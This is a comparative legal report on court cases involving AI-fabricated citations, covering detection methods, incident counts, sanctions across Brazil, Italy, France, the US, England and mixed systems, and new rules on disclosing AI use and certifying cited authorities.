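A failed search shows that a decision does not exist only if the checker knows that a real one would have turned up. This is easy to establish for citations to the *Federal Reporter*, such as "Varghese", because its volumes and pages are numbered. Failing to find a judgment from a local court is weaker evidence, because many courts publish only some of their decisions.

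Fabricated citations can be unusually hard to detect in Germany, where legal scholars estimate that courts publish only about 1% of their decisions. The federal courts publish most of their reasoned rulings, so an invented judgment of the Federal Court of Justice is easy to expose. But if a cited judgment of a small local court can't be found, it might simply be unpublished, and the opponent would have to ask that court whether the file number is real.

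A 2016 law requires French courts to make their decisions available free of charge, and they have been doing so in stages since 2021, beginning with the highest courts. Italy's Court of Cassation offers a free search of its recent rulings, and a public database of lower courts' civil decisions opened in late 2023. Brazil's Constitution makes judgments public, and anyone can search the case law of the STF and the STJ online for free. In the United States, federal courts post their opinions online for free, but many state trial court rulings are not online.

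A checker can also search for a cited case by the parties' names if the court publishes them. Published decisions in the United States and Brazil usually name the parties, except in sealed or sensitive cases, so the clerk in *Mata* could look for anyone called Varghese in the Eleventh Circuit's records. French and German courts remove the names of private individuals before publication, which protects their privacy but leaves the checker with only a court, a date and a number.

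Italy's Court of Cassation decides tens of thousands of civil cases a year and numbers them in one series, so an invented number will often belong to a real ruling on another subject, as happened in Florence. A lawyer who checks only that the number exists will miss the fabrication, and a judge may treat the citation as misrepresenting a real ruling.

Many European courts use the European Case Law Identifier (ECLI), a code made up of the letters "ECLI", the country, the court, the year and a number. Courts in Germany, France and Italy have adopted it, though not for every decision. It gives each judgment one unambiguous label, so a checker does not have to work out which citation style a lawyer has used. But the code has no built-in way to detect an invention, and an invented code may match a real but unrelated judgment.

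Brazil's case numbers do contain such a test. In 2008, the CNJ introduced a standard 20-digit number in which two digits are calculated from the other 18. To check a number, one removes those two digits, adds two zeros at the end, divides by 97 and subtracts the remainder from 98. The petition to ban ChatGPT was numbered 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000. The remainder is 9, and 98 − 9 = 89, which matches the two digits after the hyphen.

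Only about one in a hundred randomly invented case numbers would pass the check-digit test, so a lawyer or judge can detect many fabrications without a database. The test cannot detect a real number attached to an invented ruling. It also does not work for STJ appeals cited by type and serial number, because those numbers have no check digits.

### Who pays to check

American legal research can be expensive. The lawyers in *Mata* said their limited research subscription had made it difficult to find federal decisions. Federal courts charge ten cents a page for most documents in their electronic records system, capped at three dollars for a typical document, but judicial opinions are free. For someone without a lawyer, the main obstacle is probably the price of Westlaw or Lexis.

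*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that let anyone compare AI output with court records. Free access helps the person who receives a false citation as much as the person about to file one. For example, a tenant facing a landlord's lawyer needs to be able to search for a case to show that it was invented.

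Relying on a reputable publication does not remove the risk either. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that Bloomberg Law had reported. The judge found the error inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions.

### What the counts can show

The database is good evidence that the problem is widespread and involves both lawyers and people representing themselves. It also shows how courts respond when they decide to write about an error. It cannot show how often false citations occur, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated research or how many false citations go unnoticed.

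How common these decisions appear depends on the total they are compared with. Cohen-Sasson's figures imply about 151,000 new federal civil cases a year, excluding prisoners' petitions. If all 524 American decisions from 2025 had come from such cases, there would be about one for every 290 cases. Many came from state courts, which handle most American litigation, so the recorded rate across all courts is lower still. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) called an earlier total of 719 "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation.

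That fairly describes the recorded cases, but the number of undetected ones could be much larger. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. National Magazine calls that figure the start of the count, because citations that neither the judge nor either party catches never appear in the data. *Il diritto di sapere (anche quello che risponde ChatGPT)*, from the Italian newsletter Legge Zero, also describes the problem as certainly wider than Charlotin's database suggests.

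Totals also depend on what people count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's figure covers only one year but includes other problems with AI, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a "tear-jerking" victim statement.

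For these reasons, the counts cannot be used to rank common law and civil law countries by how often fabrication occurs. The American total is high partly because, as Charlotin says, court information there is more accessible. Opponents there also have a strong reason to challenge false citations, and judges often discuss them in writing. The German total omits invented rulings that judges ignore without comment, however common they are.

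A better estimate would require researchers to draw a random sample of filings in each country and look up every citation, including those no judge questioned. Automated checkers could reduce the work, but researchers would still need access to the filings and the decisions they cite. Official statistics are unlikely to provide such an estimate soon. The Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice has noted that countries still lack systematic ways to collect and analyse data on AI in their courts.

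## Does the legal tradition explain the differences in sanctions?

Legal tradition explains part of the differences in sanctions, mainly through the power it gives judges over lawyers. The weight of precedent, the textbook contrast between the two traditions, explains very little. Comparing how five legal systems would treat the same hypothetical case separates these two effects.

### One brief in five systems

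A lawyer sues on a client's behalf for €100,000, or the equivalent in local currency, and files a brief citing four high court decisions that a chatbot invented. The lawyer did not check them, the client knew nothing about it, and the client loses the case.

In Brazil, a judge applying the general code can fine the client more than €1,000 and less than €10,000 for bad-faith litigation. The client must also cover the opponent's losses and legal fees. The judge can report the lawyer to the OAB. A labour judge might fine the lawyer instead, but Toffoli's 2026 decision gives that lawyer good grounds to challenge the fine.

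Italian law sets no maximum for what the loser pays the winner under the third paragraph of article 96. In Syracuse, Spitaleri set this sum equal to the opponent's legal costs. Italy publishes standard legal fees by band of claim value, and one band covers claims between about €52,000 and €260,000, so a judge who used the same method would order the same €14,103 on this claim. The payment to the state fund adds €500 to €5,000. The total would exceed the highest fine that Brazilian law allows on this claim, but a judge who followed the Florence panel would order nothing.

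In France, the civil fine for abusive litigation can reach €10,000 whatever the value of the claim, according to French Business Law's *Article 32-1 of the French Code of civil procedure*. Members of parliament who proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale described it as a fine on one of the parties to the dispute, so the client would pay it. A warning is more likely, since French courts had gone no further by March 2026. The client could still sue the lawyer. According to Morgan Lewis, the Paris bar accepts that lawyers can be liable for AI errors and doubts that a clause in the fee agreement can limit this liability.

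A US federal judge would sanction the lawyer under Rule 11, and usually the lawyer's firm as well. The rule has no fixed maximum, but a sanction should not exceed what deterrence requires. The Oregon formula of $500 for each invented case would give $2,000 for four cases. If the lawyer then lied about the citations, the penalty could rise steeply.

An English judge can make a lawyer pay the costs wasted by false citations. If the opponent's solicitor spent ten hours looking for four nonexistent cases at £250 an hour, those costs would be £2,500. Referral to a regulator may matter more. *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* (Solicitor News) reports that the judge in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* referred two solicitors and their firm to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (Law Society of Ireland,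 2026) reports that the SRA is investigating two immigration solicitors after a tribunal found false citations in their cases.

| System | Who normally pays | Most the law allows in this case | Who disciplines the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The client | Just under €10,000, plus the opponent's losses and legal fees | OAB |
| Italy | The client, if the client loses | No fixed limit to the opponent; €5,000 to the state | Lawyers' disciplinary councils |
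| France | The client | €10,000, plus any damages | The bar's disciplinary bodies |
| US federal court | The lawyer, usually with the firm | No fixed limit; only what deters | State licensing authority; the court can also bar the lawyer from appearing |
| England | The lawyer | The costs wasted; contempt in serious cases | Solicitors Regulation Authority or Bar Standards Board |

The client pays in the three civil law systems, whereas in the two common law systems the lawyer does. The amounts do not divide by legal tradition. An Italian judge who followed the Syracuse decision would order several times as much as an American judge who followed the Oregon formula.

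### The weight of precedent

Few decisions are available to test the possible explanations. About eight publicised civil law cases show the size of a penalty for invented authority: four from Brazil, three from Italy and one from Spain. They come from different kinds of court, and reporters prefer striking cases, so one new judgment could change any pattern.

Even so, fairly consistent evidence suggests that the role of precedent does not explain the differences in sanctions. Brazilian judges did not impose their heaviest fines for inventing binding authority, and the contrast between the Spanish Constitutional Court's reprimand and the larger Syracuse award also counts against this explanation. In Alabama, Judge Manasco removed three lawyers from a case over invented support for routine points.

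Common law lawyers rely on precedent, so they cite many decisions in their briefs, which gives a chatbot more opportunities to invent one. This could help explain why common law countries have more cases of fabricated citations, but it would not make the penalty in each case heavier.

### Whom the judge can punish

Belgium shows how much sanctions depend on the judge's power over lawyers. In *Utilisation de ChatGPT dans la rédaction de conclusions*, a master's thesis comparing Belgian and American law, Janssens Gielen (2025) explains that a Belgian judge can fine a party €15 to €2,500 for abusing court procedure but cannot fine the party's lawyer. The client may sue the lawyer afterwards, but the insurer of the French- and German-speaking bars has reported that such claims are extremely rare.

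Italy's Court of Cassation faced the same limit in its June 2026 judgment on a demolition order. The judges blamed the lawyer, but their order requires the appellant to pay the €5,000 fine (Corte di Cassazione, 2026). The fine may be hard to collect. The lower court had rejected the application partly because the local register listed no living person with the appellant's stated name and date of birth. The defence attributed this to an error in the personal details.

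Judges with direct power over lawyers do not necessarily use it harshly, so that power explains who pays a sanction much better than it explains the amount. A Spanish court fined a lawyer €420 for citing nonexistent judgments, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *Lawyer who cited non-existent sentences made by Artificial Intelligence*. The judges chose that figure because it was about half the yearly price of a specialised legal AI tool. They also noted that the lawyer could have checked the references in a free public database. The lawyer had confessed and shown remorse.

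### Whether the wrong requires intent

A requirement of intent partly explains some of the mild outcomes, such as the Cologne warning, and doubt about whether carelessness counts as abuse may explain the mild outcomes in France.

But a lower threshold does not by itself produce sanctions. Belgium's highest court held in 2003 that a party can abuse court procedure without intending harm, if it acts in a way a careful person plainly would not. Yet Janssens Gielen, whose thesis explains this ruling, found no Belgian decision penalizing a lawyer for invented citations by the summer of 2025. Manasco had to find conduct equivalent to bad faith, a demanding test, yet imposed one of the more severe American penalties of 2025. The Florence panel could have relied on gross negligence but did not. Judges evidently differ in how they apply these tests as well as in which test binds them.

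### Who bears the ordinary costs

In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyer, whoever wins. If one side cites invented cases, the other bears the expense of searching for them unless the judge imposes a sanction. In England, Italy, France and Brazil, the loser normally contributes to the winner's costs, so an opponent who wins recovers some of that expense even without a sanction.

Counting fees as sanctions makes American totals look harsher than they are. *AI in the Courtroom* (Petit, 2025) reports that lawyers in an Oklahoma case from October 2025 had to pay $6,000 in penalties and $23,495.90 in fees. A system in which the loser pays might have charged much of those fees to the client without calling them a sanction. For one of the rulings in Latina, Petit reports €2,000 in penalties (higher than the Turin bar's figure of €500) and €5,391 in ordinary costs.

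Costs rules cannot explain the whole difference, because England combines ordinary costs orders with wasted costs orders against lawyers. They also leave a gap when the side that cited the invented cases wins. In 2021, a Belgian labour tribunal in Liège filled a similar gap by making a winning claimant bear a third of the costs, because the claimant's submissions of more than 100 pages had forced the other side to do needless work. Janssens Gielen suggests treating invented citations in the same way.

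### The number of cases and the passage of time

Heavy penalties are also more likely to appear where there are more cases. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 1,600 cases from 35 countries in June 2026. The United States had 1,116, Canada 173, Australia 74 and Britain 59. The other 31 countries had 178 in total, or fewer than six each on average. Even if judges everywhere chose penalties in the same way, the largest would probably still be imposed in the United States.

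Ordinary outcomes are a better basis for comparison than record sanctions, and they are much milder. *Citing the Unseen* (2026), a preprint comparing several countries, estimates that about 90% of incidents led to no formal professional sanction. Lawyers were treated less leniently than that figure suggests, because many of the people involved were not lawyers and had no licence to lose. By late 2025 lawyers made up about 43% of the filers. If all the formal professional sanctions fell on them, roughly a quarter of the lawyers received one.

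Judges also tend to become less patient as the risk becomes better known. The Florence and Syracuse cases fit this pattern, as do the American cases since 2023. In November 2025 the court of the Qatar Financial Centre held a lawyer in contempt for citing fake cases but withheld the lawyer's name, partly because this was its first such case. It warned that it would not protect anonymity in future, according to Pinsent Masons' *Courts and governments are still grappling with position of AI in litigation*.

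However, penalties have not always risen over time. The fine in *Fletcher* was smaller than the one in *Mata* nearly three years earlier, when the problem was almost unknown. Quebec offers an even closer comparison.

### What mixed systems add

Some places combine private law from the civil law tradition with courts or procedures from the common law. Their sanctions should resemble those in France or Italy if the content of private law matters more, and those in England or the United States if court powers matter more.

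Quebec has a civil code of French descent. In *Specter Aviation v. Laprade*, decided on 1 October 2025, a man without a lawyer opposed a request to give effect to a Paris arbitration award. The other side listed eight faults in his filing, including invented decisions and irrelevant references. He did not deny that AI might have hallucinated some of them. Justice Morin ordered him to pay C$5,000.

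Morin relied on article 342 of Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge penalize a "substantial breach" in the conduct of a case. As Petit explains, the breach must be serious but need not involve bad faith, and the article is separate from the provisions on abuse of procedure. Morin therefore did not have to decide whether a careless citation is abusive, a question that is an obstacle to fines in France. Quebec introduced this power in a reform that took effect in 2016, without changing its civil law tradition, so the case supports procedural powers over legal tradition as an explanation.

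Four weeks later, another judge of the same court applied the same article to another self-represented litigant, who had cited three nonexistent or wrongly cited decisions. RSSLex's *Not So Intelligent!* reports that the sum this time was C$750. The judge wanted to compensate the opponent for time spent checking, whereas Morin wanted to deter. The purpose and the number of false references explain the lower sum better than tradition or time, since both cases came before the same court within a month.

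Sanctions in the rest of Canada also count against a simple link between common law and severity. Petit lists sums of C$100 to C$1,000 ordered by other Canadian courts and tribunals, including C$100 against a lawyer. Later orders against lawyers elsewhere were far larger. According to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, an Ontario tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay C$31,150 in costs to the province's legal regulator. The tribunal treated the AI use as an aggravating factor, so the sum also reflects other misconduct.

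Louisiana's private law has French and Spanish roots, but federal judges there apply the same procedural rules as those in New York. One such judge, Jerry Edwards Jr., fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of AI training over seven misattributed quotations in a brief drafted with Claude, according to The Legal Wire's *Courts globally crack down on AI hallucinations in legal briefs*. The sanction is typical of American courts, which supports the view that sanctions depend more on the court's powers than on the state's private law, although a decision from a Louisiana state court would be a better test.

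In Scotland, a former landlord without a lawyer claimed £5,000 in unpaid rent and cited fictitious tribunal decisions and nonexistent legislation. The landlord had relied on AI in good faith. MFMac's *Case Update* (2026) notes that Sheriff MacRitchie turned to the English ruling in *Ayinde* for guidance. Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff rejects AI-derived submissions in rent arrears claim by party litigant* reports that the sheriff dismissed the claim and gave a warning but did not find the landlord in contempt. Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff warns against AI-generated arguments after fake cases cited* reports that another litigant without a lawyer, in an appeal over insurance charges, also received only a warning for citing fictitious cases.

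These warnings resemble the French ones, but civil law probably has little to do with it. English and Canadian tribunals often treat people without lawyers just as gently. As of July 2026, MFMac (2026) knew of no reported Scottish case in which a lawyer had misused AI in court, so it is not yet clear how Scottish judges would treat such a lawyer.

According to *Citing the Unseen*, a South African court referred a lawyer to the Legal Practice Council, the profession's regulator, for misusing ChatGPT. South Africa's private law is largely Roman-Dutch, but its procedure draws heavily on that of England, where such referrals are common. The administrative court in Milan also made a referral, so the South African referral cannot be clearly attributed to either tradition.

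### The strongest case for tradition

The mixed systems are an imperfect test because their courts borrowed much of their procedure from the common law, so an apparent effect of procedure may be an effect of tradition. In England and the United States, contempt, inherent powers and wasted costs orders reflect an old idea that lawyers are officers of the court and answer to the judge for how they conduct a case.

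Continental systems tend to leave more of the discipline of lawyers to the bar. Janssens Gielen considers amending Belgium's Judicial Code, on the model of Rule 11, to require lawyers to verify their sources and to let courts sanction them directly. The thesis acknowledges that direct sanctions would conflict with the profession's right to regulate itself. Belgian law also forbids judges to lay down general rules for future cases, so a Belgian judge cannot issue personal rules on AI as some American judges have. This ban goes back to the Napoleonic code and to the distrust of judges after the French Revolution.

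According to this argument, legal tradition determines how much authority judges have over lawyers, which in turn determines who bears the consequences of a fabricated case. The argument fits the five-system table well. The main exception is Spain, a civil law country whose courts can penalize lawyers directly. Qatar is also a civil law country, but it fits the argument because the court that found contempt there is a separate commercial court built largely on common law lines.

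### The strongest case for powers and local experience

Legislatures can change a judge's powers without changing the legal tradition. Both payments that Spitaleri ordered in Syracuse were based on later additions to article 96. Quebec similarly changed its judges' powers through article 342. If a single amendment can lead a country's courts to order substantial payments instead of issuing warnings, legal tradition is at most an indirect cause of the differences in sanctions.

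The variation in sanctions within civil law is the best evidence for this view. Courts in Florence and Syracuse reached opposite results under the same article within a year. A Spanish lawyer paid €420, a Brazilian lawyer paid 9.9% of the value of a claim, and French lawyers paid nothing. Common law outcomes vary at least as much, from the Canadian lawyer's C$100 to the loss of an entire case in New York. Because sanctions vary so much within each tradition, knowing a court's tradition helps little in predicting the size of the sanction.

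The two arguments are compatible. Legal tradition is a reasonable guide to whether the lawyer or the client will pay, but the amount depends more on the wording of the local rule, how the lawyer behaved after someone found the error, and how familiar the judge already was with the problem.

France could provide a clearer test. If its judges start to impose the existing civil fine for invented cases without a change in the law, growing experience would be the best explanation. If they only issue warnings until parliament gives them the power to sanction careless lawyers, the lack of that power would be the better explanation.

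## What new rules have courts, legislatures and bar associations made?

Florida and California both require someone to check that cited authorities exist, and Texas, Connecticut and Ontario have adopted or proposed similar rules. The two states differ on disclosure. In May 2026 Florida's highest court barred the state's judges from requiring anyone to disclose the use of AI in a court filing, and four months later California's governor signed a law that requires lawyers to disclose it.

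### Disclosing the use of AI

Disclosure rules help judges and opponents identify which documents may need a closer look. Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration from anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content. One federal trial court in Texas makes lawyers certify their use of generative AI on the first page of a brief, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

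California's Senate Bill 574 (SB 574) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), requires a lawyer who uses generative AI in legal work to disclose this to the court "for all documents submitted to the court". The law does not specify how to make the disclosure, nor does it define "the court". ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* notes that this omission leaves open whether a California lawyer must also disclose AI use in federal court.

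Disclosure depends on the honesty of the person who may have cited invented cases. In a 2025 immigration case, Canada's Federal Court had to question a lawyer repeatedly about decisions it could not find before the lawyer admitted using an AI research tool. Disclosure also becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI, because the same notice on most briefs does little to help a judge identify which ones contain invented cases.

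Several of Florida's judicial circuits had required filers to disclose AI use and certify that their documents were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) calls these local orders reasonable but raises the more practical objection that they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. The court barred judges from imposing such requirements in any form, though they may still warn people about AI and regulate its use by court staff. Under a 2024 circular, filers in Singapore's courts similarly do not have to declare AI use unless the court asks, but they remain responsible for everything they submit.

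England may require disclosure of AI use mainly for evidence. A working group of the Civil Justice Council (CJC), which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, proposes that lawyers make a declaration essentially where AI has generated evidence, according to Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Written arguments would need only the name of the lawyer who takes responsibility for them. The CJC's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) also exempts transcription and spell checking.

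The distinction is sensible because a judge can look up a precedent but has no database for checking what a witness remembers. The proposals are not yet rules. The consultation closed on 14 April 2026, with a final report to follow, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

A practice note from the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, quoted in Bacina's *Cite Unseen*, forbids lawyers to use AI to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references.

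Italy's general AI law, Law 132/2025, instead requires professionals to tell clients clearly which AI systems they use. It also limits them to using AI for supporting tasks. Clients have a direct interest in knowing, because under article 96 of the Italian code of civil procedure courts can order them to pay for a lawyer's unchecked research. But the notice will not help the judge or the opponent find a false citation.

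### Certifying that authorities exist

A certification rule makes the signer responsible for the citations, whether or not AI produced them. Recent American rules and proposals differ in whom they cover and what they require.

| State | Who must comply | Requirement for citations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | In force since 15 June 2026 |
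| California (SB 574) | Lawyers | A responsible lawyer has personally verified each one | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Texas | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval, June 2026 |
| Connecticut | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Filers verify AI citations | Proposed, April 2026 |

In Florida, a signer already had to confirm that there were good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause on authorities has no such qualification, so a lawyer who cites a fabricated authority breaks it even if they sincerely trusted the chatbot that produced it. After giving the signer a chance to respond, a judge can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The Supreme Court of Florida adopted the change before inviting public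 comments, which it accepted until 11 August.

The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) proposes a rule against fabricated authority and explains that the rule would not cover disputes about the interpretation or persuasive force of existing authorities. A lawyer would break the rule by inventing a holding for a real case, but not by reading the case too generously. Judges would have to match the penalty to the violation, and before dismissing a case they would have to try a lesser sanction or explain why none would work.

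The proposal would also make sanctions easier to impose. The existing Texas rule covers only filings that are both groundless and made in bad faith or to harass someone. Under the draft, any one of these faults would be enough.

The Supreme Court of Texas expected these changes to take effect on 1 October. However, a list of its orders up to 22 September (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026) contains only the preliminary approval, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations* that Connecticut's draft would allow penalties severe enough to end a case.

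California's law requires lawyers to have "personally verified" every citation in a court paper, whether it came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or an old brief, but does not define the phrase. The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), thinks reasonable verification of AI output may mean confirming that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. An earlier draft required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation. Legislators deleted "read", so a lawyer might argue that a quick database search is enough. Such a search would expose most invented cases but miss false quotations and misrepresented holdings.

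Another law firm, Farella Braun + Martel, objected that lawyers could no longer delegate citation checking to junior staff, which might make legal services more expensive. Ontario avoids this cost. Since December 2024, its courts have required a signed statement that the authorities in a written argument are authentic, but the lawyer may authorise someone else to sign it.

California also changed, perhaps by accident, what clients can be fined for. The state's equivalent of Rule 11 protects represented clients from fines for violating "paragraph (2)", which used to cover baseless legal arguments. Legislators put the new citation rule in paragraph (2) without updating the cross-reference. ComplexDiscovery noticed the problem before the vote, but it remains in the final law. Read literally, the law protects clients from fines for their lawyers' unverified citations, but no longer from fines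 for their baseless legal arguments.

There is little evidence yet that certification reduces fabrication. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas planned to tighten its AI rule from December 2025 because it had seen "an increasing number of filings" that nobody had properly checked. Demir observes that the number of cases keeps growing while institutions respond. Neither observation shows how many false citations there would have been without the rules. A fair test would compare a state that changed its rules, such as Florida, with similar states that did not.

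### Providing copies and links

Rules that require a copy of each decision, or a link to it, make the filer open the source or at least try to. They also save the opponent and the judge a search. The administrative tribunal in Orléans warned a lawyer who had cited case law without supplying copies, and Judge Wingate in Mississippi now requires printouts from his own staff.

Links to authorities are easier to provide than copies, but they prove less. In *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario case from 2025, a lawyer's written argument included links to the authorities it cited. One led to an unrelated case and another to an error page. The lawyer still filed invented cases, but the links let the judge discover the problem quickly. Even when a link leads to a real decision, someone still has to read the decision to check that it supports the argument.

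A rule requiring links to cited judgments is harder for self-represented litigants to follow where fewer judgments are freely available online. In Canada or Brazil, they can link to free databases, but a German litigant citing a local court may have nothing to link to. Without exceptions, such a rule could exclude genuine authority as well as false citations.

### Limiting how judges use AI

Most rules for judges require a human to make the decision. Under Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025, the judge must make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing a ruling. Until the EU's AI Act is fully in effect, using AI in the ordinary courts requires authorisation from the Ministry of Justice.

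A rule of this kind would not necessarily have prevented the Acre ruling. The judge formally made that decision by signing it, but he did not check the precedents in his aide's draft. Restrictions on AI tools address this problem more directly. In January 2026 Spain's judicial council told judges to use only AI systems provided by the council or the justice authorities for their judicial work. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy that allows the state's lower courts to use only approved AI tools, requires them to record each use, and forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or decide cases. The policy predates the Indian Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on fake precedents.

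In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT and told the national judicial council to write guidelines, which the council adopted that December. The court stressed that AI must not replace human reasoning and that judges should be open about how they used it. Brazil's Resolution 615, by contrast, lets judges decide whether to disclose AI use in a ruling.

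English guidance for judges, first published in December 2023 and updated since, is advisory. It says that AI chatbots are a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify elsewhere, and that judges are personally responsible for what they issue. Judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory research, so the parties may never learn that a judge used AI. The guidelines for judges in New South Wales are stricter and rule out using generative AI to write the reasons for a judgment or analyse evidence.

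California has separate rules for courts and lawyers. Rule of Court 10.430 required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025, and Demir notes that these policies must address hallucinated output. A separate standard covers judges' use of AI when deciding cases. One draft of SB 574 would have made judges disclose whether anyone had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling, but legislators removed this requirement and only told the state's Judicial Council to revisit the standard. California lawyers must therefore disclose AI use to judges, but the new law places no equivalent duty on judges. Yet in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California judge put an invented case into a ruling after a lawyer had warned her about it.

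SB 574 is stricter with arbitrators, who decide disputes privately under an agreement between the parties. They may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. ComplexDiscovery points out that the law has no provision on what happens to an award if an arbitrator breaks this rule.

Rules for judges are also harder for a party to enforce. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed a lawsuit by a man who alleged that a state judge had let AI decide his case. Judge Gloria Navarro held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so the state judge was immune even if the allegation was true. A party in that position would have to appeal or complain to the body that disciplines judges.

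### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. It treats a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Systems for purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, are excluded from this category. Brazil's Resolution 615, by contrast, treats a tool that finds relevant precedents as low-risk.

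Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties could make a court's own AI research tool less likely to invent precedents. They apply less clearly to a general chatbot that a judge uses without permission, because a system's classification depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends. They do not cover ordinary research by lawyers, who cause most of the known fabrications that don't come from self-represented litigants.

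The rules for this group were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. After the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed a new date of 2 December 2027.

### Training and supervision

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion applies existing professional rules rather than creating new ones. Lawyers can breach their duty of competence by relying on AI output without appropriate verification, but how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow them and receive training. The opinion is advisory because each state regulates its own lawyers.

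California may write similar duties into its professional rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add comments on internal AI policies and on instructing assistants who are not lawyers. Another comment would explain that honesty towards a court includes checking that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The second public comment period closed on 6 August 2026, and the state's Supreme Court must adopt the changes before they take effect.

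France's national bar also issued guidance in March 2026. Guidance and training are easy to introduce, but they depend on people following them. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the law firm's earlier warning to its lawyers about AI did not prevent the false citations. Requiring lawyers to record who opened each authority would probably have worked better, because a colleague could have seen before filing that the record was empty.

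### Who makes the rules

Common law courts tend to make rules themselves, while civil law countries tend to rely on legislatures or judicial councils. Courts in Florida, Texas, New South Wales and Singapore made or proposed rules for the people who appear before them. Common law judges can also set out a duty in an ordinary judgment. Bacina notes that the Cayman Islands Court of Appeal did so in October 2025, when it told lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources. In Italy the rules came from parliament, while Brazil, Spain and Colombia left them to judicial councils.

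California is the clearest exception because its legislature has passed a statute regulating lawyers' research. ComplexDiscovery reports that Erin Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer, objects to the statute and asks whether the legislature or the courts should regulate how lawyers use AI. Fraser also argues that the statute's ban on delegating "the practice of law" to AI could cover research and drafting, because California courts have never settled what that phrase means. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a narrower ban on "fully handing over" core legal work. That reading is more workable, but the statute does not contain the word "fully".

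The choice of instrument also affects whom the rules cover. The American court rules focus on people who file documents, while the Spanish, Colombian and Brazilian councils mainly regulate judges and court staff because they oversee the judiciary. Bar associations in those countries generally regulate lawyers, so a judicial council can require judges to verify every precedent but may have no power over a lawyer who supplies a false one.

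### Are new rules necessary?

The federal Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule on AI use but decided against it. The November 2023 proposal would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked all the text it produced. The wording, quoted in King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024), covered legal analysis as well as citations.

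The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule in June 2024. *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* explains that existing rules already require people to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and adds that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense." To support this, the notice cites a rule that concerns bankruptcy appeals, presumably by mistake.

Bloomberg Law reported that several lawyers had told the court the certificate was unnecessary. Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules* adds that other lawyers wanted a stricter rule. It also reports that scholars worry orders about AI could discourage lawyers from using it and create more obstacles for people without lawyers. In England, the Bar Council (2026), which represents barristers, told the Civil Justice Council's consultation that professional standards are already robust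 enough.

The Fifth Circuit did not need a certificate to punish fabrication. In the later case of *Fletcher v. Experian*, it fined a lawyer $2,500 under its existing powers. But the outcome under those powers is uncertain. In August 2026 the same court found that briefs in a citizenship case contained a quotation it could not locate in any opinion. It held one of the claims forfeited because the briefing was so defective, but it took no action against the lawyers, and its opinion does not mention AI.

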